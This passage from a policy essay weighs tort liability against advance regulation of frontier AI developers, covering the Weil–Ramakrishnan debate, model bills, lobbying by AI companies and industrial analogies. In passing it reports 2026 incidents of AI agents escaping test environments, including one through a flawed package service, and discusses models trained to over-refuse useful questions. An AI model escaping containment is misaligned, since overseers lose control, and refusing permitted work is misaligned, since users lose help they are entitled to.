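Strict liability does not face this constitutional problem, but scholars disagree about whether it would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan objects that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. In one of his examples, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals cryptocurrency. In another, a medical model suggests a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. A developer liable in every such case might withhold a useful model or train it to refuse too many questions.

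Weil replies that governments can reward AI's wider benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers will still find it worthwhile after paying for the harm it causes.

Ramakrishnan answers that subsidies would have to be extremely specific. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth 50 cents to the average user, earns the developer 1 cent, and causes 5 cents of expected harm through misuse. Under strict liability the developer loses 4 cents on every answer, so it trains the model to refuse, and society loses 45 cents each time. A $1 billion research grant would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answers. The government would have to pay at least 4 cents for each answer, and work out a similar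 payment for every other kind of useful but risky question. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing for a justified answer, if courts judged it correctly.

The answer is worth far more to users than the harm it does, but the developer cannot easily charge them more for each risky answer, because many people use chatbots for free or pay a flat monthly fee. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument for everyday misuse.

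He has a weaker case when a model itself does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Nobody benefits from an AI system that deceives patients or steals identities, so making the developer pay does not discourage anything useful in the same way. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness in such cases comes close to the Rhode Island bill. The main difference is that the developer could still defend itself by showing it took reasonable care.

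The two scholars disagree most about catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan points out that general-purpose models have so many uses that developers cannot foresee every misuse, which also makes the risk hard to insure. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that a developer could use the best available safeguards and still release a model that is too dangerous. That developer might not be liable for negligence, since courts rarely ask whether a company should have waited.

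### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for states to adopt. The bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable only for "catastrophic harm", which it defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

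The bill uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and applies only to developers whose general-purpose models could cause harm on this scale. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The bill exempts ordinary users, cloud providers, universities and companies that build products on someone else's model, though other laws would still apply to them.

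A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design. It also could not rely on contracts that force victims into arbitration or make its business customers cover its losses. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm or that its contribution was too remote. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

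The bill adopts only the first part of Weil's plan. It does not require insurance or provide punitive damages for near misses. It would not cover Weil's clinical trial, since 100 injuries and $10 million in losses are far below the thresholds. The bill would therefore apply mainly to disasters that a developer might be unable to pay for, but it lacks the measures Weil designed for that problem.

The bill could also reach further than its title suggests. Its thresholds for deaths and injuries cover everything a developer's models do over 12 months, not just single events. If hundreds of millions of people asked a company's models for medical advice, 100 deaths from mistaken but reasonable answers could make the company strictly liable for all of them. Ramakrishnan's objection about useful answers would then apply to this bill too. Applying the threshold to each event separately would largely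 avoid this problem.

### The limits Weil concedes

Weil accepts that the plan fails if catastrophes happen without enough smaller accidents first. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With a $10 billion insurance limit, that maximum is $10 trillion, but it falls to $100 billion if there are only ten near misses per catastrophe. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as for new drugs.

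Events in 2026 give some reason to expect near misses. LawAI (2026) reported that, within a few weeks of each other, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. But Weil's method also needs a victim who can prove a loss and sue, and the victims of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had small losses or did not notice the attacks. Counting accidents therefore overstates how often developers would have to pay.

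Liability also gives developers too little reason to share safety research. A company that discovers a better way to control its models pays less in damages, but gains nothing when its rivals copy the method and avoid accidents. Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) recommends prizes, public funding and philanthropy to support this work.

Races between companies create another problem for liability. If one developer publishes details that help others catch up, the leading company may rush out its next model with fewer checks. People hurt by that model could sue the company that released it, but not the developer whose publication prompted the rush. Weil would consider exempting developers from antitrust law so that they could share safety research or agree to slow down.

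Developers could also move to countries with weaker liability laws. American victims could still sue them, but might be unable to collect from a company with few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

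## The case for making regulation the main instrument

Van der Merwe and colleagues gave six main reasons why tort law should play only a subsidiary role:

- Victims often cannot link an injury to a particular developer's model.
- No developer could pay for the largest catastrophes, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think it unfair.
- Some harms, such as interference in an election, do not injure anyone in a way that a court can easily compensate.
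- Tort law develops slowly, because cases can take years and most of them settle before a judge sets a precedent.
- Judges and juries may lack the expertise to assess AI safety, and many of the experts who could help them have ties to the developers.
- Liability depends on each company's own view of the risk, so the companies that most underestimate the danger may release the most models. A rule applies to optimists and pessimists alike.

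One of the three, Ketan Ramakrishnan, briefly leaned toward liability. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging. His article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that year is the most developed case for regulation. In it he argues that liability of any kind gives developers some harmful incentives, which courts cannot remove by changing the liability rules.

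### Why a developer might avoid looking for danger

Liability can discourage a company from testing its product. Bad results can drive away customers even if nobody sues. If someone does sue, the plaintiff can use the results to show that the product was capable of causing the injury. The results may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Tests can also help a company by showing that it was careful, but a company that suspects an expensive problem may prefer not to test.

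Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $50 million fix would remove it. Victims win 80 per cent of the time if they can show that the developer found the flaw and ignored it, but only 20 per cent if the developer never tested the model.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
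|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $2 million | $10 million |
| Test and fix any flaw | $6 million | $6 million |
| Test but leave any flaw | $9 million | $11 million |

Testing and fixing is best for society, but the developer saves $4 million by not testing. If the law requires the test, a developer that finds the flaw will choose to fix it, because the fix costs $50 million and leaving the flaw would cost an average of $80 million in damages from lawsuits. The regulator therefore doesn't need to require the fix.

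Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for other products. American regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, but have much weaker powers over AI developers. Outsiders also depend heavily on what developers choose to study, because most of the leading experts and the most advanced models are inside a few companies. Nobody yet understands well how a model might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan thinks learning more about these dangers may be the most urgent task in governing AI, but the threat of damages discourages the companies best placed to do it.

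Under strict liability, plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness. In the example, the developer would then choose to test if victims could win more than 60 per cent of the time without the results. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and developers could still avoid creating evidence of that. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model. A developer can run it on its own servers and log what users do, or publish the weights so that anyone can use the model without leaving a record. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to trace the attack to the published model. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier release under either strict liability or negligence, though under negligence a court might find that choice careless.

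Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about the effect of lawsuits. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry that found thorough safety records can greatly reduce a company's liability. Both views can be right, because a record of a problem will help the company in court if it fixed the problem and hurt it if it ignored the problem.

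### Gambling under threat of insolvency

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that a developer has little left to lose once it has caused a disaster and expects the damages to bankrupt it. The company keeps working while the case is pending, which may take years.

Suppose the company has $40 billion and can choose between two projects. The safe one will certainly earn $10 billion. The risky one has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 10 per cent chance of causing a new $200 billion disaster, and otherwise earns nothing. The table shows the average amount shareholders would have left after the company paid any damages.

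| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier disaster | $50 billion | $46 billion |
| The company owes $100 billion for an earlier disaster | Nothing | $4 billion |

For society, the safe project is worth $10 billion and the risky project loses an average of $10 billion. A healthy company chooses the safe project, but a company that owes $100 billion chooses the risky one, because only a huge success can save it and a second disaster would cost its shareholders nothing more.

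Developers are already racing to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster. He doubts that the prospect of a government rescue would prevent this, since the directors could still expect to lose money, status and power if the company failed. The problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because the company has some chance of winning its case and may worry that reckless behaviour before the trial will turn the jury against it.

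This argument is narrower than the one about testing. It applies only after a company has come close to ruin, and any ruinous debt has the same effect, including a bank loan or a very large fine. But it is a problem for Weil's plan, which would impose punitive damages of billions of dollars on companies whose models had done little harm so far. More developers would then face bankruptcy while still able to build dangerous models. A regulator with the power to halt their work could prevent the gamble.

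### Changes that Ramakrishnan considers insufficient

Ramakrishnan considers four ways that legislatures could improve liability. Each would apply only after a victim had successfully sued.

- A developer would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm.
- It would also owe extra damages if it had not hired competent independent experts to look for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, directors and senior officers would be personally liable if the company had not hired such experts.
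- The company would owe penalties or extra damages, and its directors might be personally liable, if it caused a catastrophe that it could plausibly have prevented by using a precaution that a comparable developer already used.

He thinks these ideas deserve study but doubts that they could outweigh the incentives that liability creates. His article explains this only briefly, but the testing example shows the difficulty. When victims win 20 per cent of the time without test results, the developer will test if the extra damages for skipping the test exceed $2 billion, on top of the $1 billion it would already owe. A large developer could pay that, so extra damages would work. But if victims win only 2 per cent of the time, the extra damages have to exceed $29 billion, so the measure is weakest against the companies that are best at hiding their mistakes.

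Personal liability would make directors care about losses the company could not pay for. But like company liability, it depends on someone tracing the harm to the company and winning in court. A duty to test, backed by inspections, applies whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work. Independent experts, either officials or private firms, would have legal power to check that developers had done this properly. Legislators would also have to decide which developers the law covers.

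Many proposals address this by measuring how much computing power a developer used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it uses more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Computing power is also hard to count. Developers restart failed training runs and use one model to write training data for another, and the law would have to specify how much of this work counts.

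In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Spending is easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and a high threshold exempts small firms. Such a law could also address dangers not tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. It could cover accidents during internal tests, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which a law about public releases might miss.

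Bank regulation in the United States relies partly on supervising the bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs change little after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one at a time. AI developers, however, constantly modify and combine their models, which makes it hard to say when a model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report on all their models at regular intervals and disclose any major decision in between.

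A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. A more serious problem would arise if firms well below the threshold could build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

Lawmakers still propose computing thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposed federal law would combine computing and financial thresholds, according to Quartz (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

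### Transparency and licensing

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be. Under a transparency scheme, a developer can build and release what it likes as long as it discloses what the law requires, such as its safety plan, test results and accidents. Under a licensing scheme, it must wait for permission, which the regulator can refuse.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a licensing scheme could work at three stages. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trains a model. OpenAI would need a second licence to train the model and a third to release it. To get and keep these licences, the companies would have to protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities during training and before release, and monitor how people used it afterwards. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent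 theft during training. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, has also proposed three kinds of licence, including one for any training run above 10^25 operations.

A transparency law might have made OpenAI publish its safety plan before its July 2026 tests and report the escape from the test environment afterwards. Under a licensing law, officials could have examined that environment first and objected to the package service that connected it to the outside. They would probably not have found the unknown flaw in that service, so a licence would have prevented the escape only if they had insisted on complete isolation.

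Some proposals fall between the two, requiring no general licence but letting the government intervene. Anthropic (2026) would have developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire outside evaluators and disclose the results. The government could block or delay a dangerous release. OpenAI's proposal also includes an evaluator, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not stop a release. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on developers.

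So far, American legislatures have preferred transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that such laws do not require a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risk. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

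### Weil's reply

Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks that juries would under his plan, but earlier and with less information. A jury sees how a particular system failed and hears from experts on both sides. Weil adds that no list of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level could guarantee safety.

A strong objection to detailed safety rules and licensing is that a regulator could easily refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. An official who must approve or refuse a model has to decide how much risk is too much, then measure the model against that limit. Smith, who supports licensing, concedes that the science of testing AI is in its infancy.

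The objection is much weaker against a duty to test and disclose. In the earlier example, the $1 million test is worth its cost to society if the chance of a flaw is above 2 per cent. The regulator does not need to know whether the chance is 5 per cent or 50 per cent, because the test will help to show this. Juries also need the results. Weil expects juries to be better informed than regulators, but they may not be if developers have avoided the relevant research.

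Weil's comparison also assumes that a smaller accident comes first. If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, the jury's better information comes too late to prevent it, and the developer cannot pay. The argument about limited assets therefore still holds wherever there are no near misses, as Weil accepts. The argument about gambling also holds, because by the time a developer faces ruin, a regulator deciding whether to halt its work can examine the disaster it has already caused.

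Weil's better answer to the worry about overconfident developers is compulsory insurance. But the regulator that sets the required coverage would have to estimate the worst possible harm before release, when it knows least.

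## The case for uniform rules with limits on lawsuits, and what AI companies have sought

Weil and Ramakrishnan would both give developers new legal duties. Other scholars, many members of Congress and some AI companies worry more that developers will face too many duties, set by too many courts and legislatures. They want one set of national safety rules, limits on lawsuits, or both. The usual way to get national rules is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

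### The argument for uniformity

A developer normally releases a model in every state at once. If the model harms people in ten states, the developer may face ten different rules on whether software is a product, whether victims can recover purely financial losses, and how large punitive damages can be. Legislatures are adding to these differences. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills would make developers and the businesses that use their models jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Building a separate model for each state would be impractical, so developers may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere.

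Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has used this argument to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In passages that Weil quotes, Frazier warns of "ambiguous liability requirements" and of companies having to "navigate dozens of state-level laws". Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because "societal norms around AI are still forming". And Frazier doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply that law consistently.

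Lawsuits can be especially hard on small developers. Suppose defending a serious case costs $5 million, whoever wins. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but a quarter for a start-up with $20 million. The start-up might withhold a safe product because it could not afford to defend it in court. Both companies also have to guess how a jury will judge their decisions after an accident, when the danger may look more obvious than it did before.

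Dean Ball, who wrote the proposal for company-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, wants to keep tort liability narrow. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he objected to leaving highly technical questions to "random judges and juries". He expects a liability law written for catastrophes would soon extend to ordinary problems, because lawyers would persuade courts to count them as "critical harms". He would rather let contracts settle much of the risk. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model can agree in advance with the developer on who will pay for a wrong diagnosis, and each can then insure its share.

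Contracts work less well for people who never dealt with the developer. A reader pointed out to Ball that an injured bystander has not agreed to any contract and can do much less than the developer to prevent the accident. Ball replied that contracts help with some harms to outsiders, but accepted that they do not deal with catastrophes. For those, he outlined a compromise that would keep some liability.

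Weil replies to Frazier that negligence law is already much the same in every state, since plaintiffs everywhere must prove the same basic elements. Strict liability would not require particular precautions, so states would have none to disagree about. This answers the worry that states will tell developers to do different things, but it does not make the amount a developer would owe predictable, because states would still differ on punitive damages and on which losses plaintiffs can recover.

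Uniformity is a weak argument for reducing liability, because a national rule can be strict. Weil himself sees a case for federal liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would preempt certain state AI rules while making developers liable for foreseeable harm. According to Mondaq's article of the same title, the draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which is nearly the opposite of Ball's approach. Legislators can protect small developers separately by exempting them, as the California and New York laws do.

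### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Some proposals would limit lawsuits only for companies that accept outside checks. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems. As first drafted, it gave the developer of a certified system a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

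ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick that deters harm and immunity as a carrot that rewards companies for accepting audits and disclosing what they find. In principle, a company that no longer fears being sued over its test results can be open about them, which would address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing.

Protection from lawsuits gives a certified company less reason to do more than the certifier requires. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion, a regulator required $20 million of monitoring, and the developer spent another $30 million to avoid the liability that remained. If the monitoring alone gave it complete protection, it would spend only the $20 million. The yearly chance of a $100 billion loss would then be 0.16 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, so the developer would save $30 million while other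 people bore an extra $60 million in expected harm. Exchanging legal protection for certification works only if the certifier's standard is close to the ideal level of care.

Developers also have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also says that obeying federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

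Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill proposes a narrower exchange, limited to AI used by professionals. It would protect developers from some civil claims if they were open about how their models work, and would leave doctors, lawyers and other licensed users responsible for the advice they give. Developers that acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct would get no immunity, according to NBC News. A professional can check the model's answer and usually carries insurance, but there is no such intermediary when a model attacks a stranger's computer.

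### What companies asked for in 2024 and 2025

The first big fight was over California's SB 1047, which combined ex ante regulation with liability. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the Attorney General sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models.

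Anthropic, by contrast, asked California legislators in July 2024 to remove most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred, and to rely more on making companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After legislators adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

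In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from laws of this kind. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under the proposal, companies that volunteered their models for federal review could receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive should be avoiding "the state stuff". The Verge observed that the proposal contained no ideas about how AI should be governed. Ball, who is not enthusiastic about state regulation, told The Verge that the request "confuses me a little bit".

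The House of Representatives went further in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulations. Weil objected that the moratorium offered no federal protection in place of the state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it publicly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed White House officials to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The President cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Congress would still have to pass the proposal.

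### What they asked for in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about liability again in 2026. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, the audit law SB 315, which Anthropic says it had advocated for.

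By then OpenAI had become friendlier to state safety laws. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the states had agreed on. The following month, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common baseline, a process he called "reverse federalism". But OpenAI still wanted national rules to replace the state ones. Khan found that its blueprint described preemption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the federal system would depend on.

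Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Even then, Anthropic's framework would override state law only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing, and would preserve people's existing rights to sue.

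Anthropic then circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would preempt some state AI laws. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

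Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

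An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework, but the draft appears to be narrower on blocking models. One option in the framework would let an agency seek to stop a developer's further releases if the developer had failed to complete an independent evaluation, or if an evaluator had found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The draft sets a higher bar by using the word "imminent". A judge might well decide that a model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss posed no imminent danger, even though its expected cost is $1 billion a year.

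Political spending does not always match these public positions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group campaigned for national rules in place of state ones, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York safety law that Lehane later praised. Anthropic's spending was closer to its stated position. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

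### Bills that would widen liability

While companies sought limits on lawsuits, some legislators wanted to make suing easier. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

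The bill would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. A business that used the developer's system could be liable if it misused or modified the system without permission. Otherwise, the business could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would therefore settle nationally whether software is a product. This would give developers some of the certainty Frazier wants, but with more liability instead of less.

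The escapes of 2026 led to proposals aimed at AI agents. On September 30, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to impose both kinds of liability on the developers and operators of agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

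A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for people who have no contract with a developer to sue when its agents cause harm. Ball's contracts would often leave these bystanders out. Trahan is also a sponsor of the leading House bill on advance regulation, so she is pursuing both liability and regulation.

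### Where the federal bills stand

That House bill began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

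The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption and strengthened the rules on audits and incident reports, and these changes persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, to endorse the bill. ARI was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates. After the Hugging Face incident, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

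In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been leading talks on a bill that would create a duty of care and a blocking power and preempt state laws. Stan reported in September that they had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised objections that month (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and in October she released her own framework for catastrophic risks.

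None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was revised again in November, but bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats. That may help the CLAIM Act and hurt broad preemption, although neither issue divides strictly by party. Hawley, a Republican, wants more liability, and Trahan, a Democrat, accepts some preemption.

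### Do companies prefer one tool?

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones, and has twice supported limits on liability in return for voluntary review or published safety reports. It has been less consistent about state safety laws, opposing SB 1047 when the bill was close to becoming law but later praising milder state laws as a model for Congress.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted less enforcement before harm occurs and more reliance on liability. By 2026 it wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block models, while keeping existing liability. It also supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which apply to it, so AI companies do not always oppose whichever tool is closest to binding them.

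A better explanation for much of this record is that companies accept rules close to what they already do and resist large or unpredictable new costs from either tool. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were those that followed industry practice. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to costs beyond paperwork, as jury trials do. Anthropic's support for a blocking power fits this explanation less well, though its draft bill would let the government use that power only in extreme cases.

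Self-interest need not explain every change. Anthropic may have changed its mind because, like Ramakrishnan, it came to think that dangerous capabilities were emerging. Its lobbying on the word "imminent" will be a better test of how much advance control it will accept than its general support for regulation.

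## Losses larger than the company: oil, toxic waste and nuclear power

Oil wells, chemical plants and nuclear reactors can do more damage than their owners can pay for. In theory, a judgment-proof firm spends too little on safety because it ignores any harm beyond its own assets. Economists have tested this prediction by studying how oil and chemical companies responded when the law changed how much they could lose. Congress has also tried several remedies that lawmakers could adapt for AI.

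### Texas oil producers

Oil companies are supposed to plug a well with cement when production ends, because an open well can pollute groundwater. A company with few assets may instead close down and leave the job to the state. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that in 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on oil and gas producers, usually because the company no longer existed. The small companies that together produced a fifth of Texas's oil and gas had left almost all of the state's abandoned wells.

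In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a form of financial assurance. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond. Nearly all producers bought their bonds from insurers, which promised to pay the state if a producer went bankrupt without cleaning up. Insurers charged more when they thought this was likely. In Boomhower's example, a low-risk company with five wells might pay $330 a year and a high-risk one $2,475.

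Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, on a date that state officials had assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that renewed just before the rule began with those that renewed just after. The share leaving the industry rose by about 5 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 per cent. Small companies accounted for nearly all of the increase, according to the final figures in the online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

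| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies: share leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies: share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry | About 16 | About 3 |

Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent. The blowout figure is less reliable than the others because it compares the whole state before and after the law passed, and other things may have changed. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a fall of 51 per cent.

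Some of this improvement came from drillers with the worst environmental records leaving the market and larger, more careful firms taking over their share of production, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The theory predicts this, since some companies had been profitable only because other people would pay for their accidents.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

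A large company can limit its losses by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, because the parent does not normally owe the subsidiary's debts. Superfund, the 1980 federal law on toxic waste sites, makes polluters pay for cleanup. Some federal appeals courts made a parent pay if it had the power to control the subsidiary that caused the pollution. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected that test in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

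*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where they already had it. The study covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Their output did not measurably rise, so the extra waste probably came from spending less on prevention. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, whose parents had gained most from the ruling.

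This is good evidence that liability deters companies that can pay, because subsidiaries took less care when their parents' money was no longer at risk. But the effect was modest, perhaps because these plants still had to obey environmental regulations and could still lose their own assets.

### Moving the danger into small companies

In 1973 Allied Chemical transferred production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and waste flowed into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*). A judge fined Allied $13.2 million for its own pollution of the river.

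Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy between 1967 and 1980. During this period, courts became more willing to hold companies liable for diseases that appear years after workers are exposed to a hazard. They linked this change to more small corporations entering the riskiest industries. Because the study compares industries with one another, something else about the risky ones could explain part of the difference.

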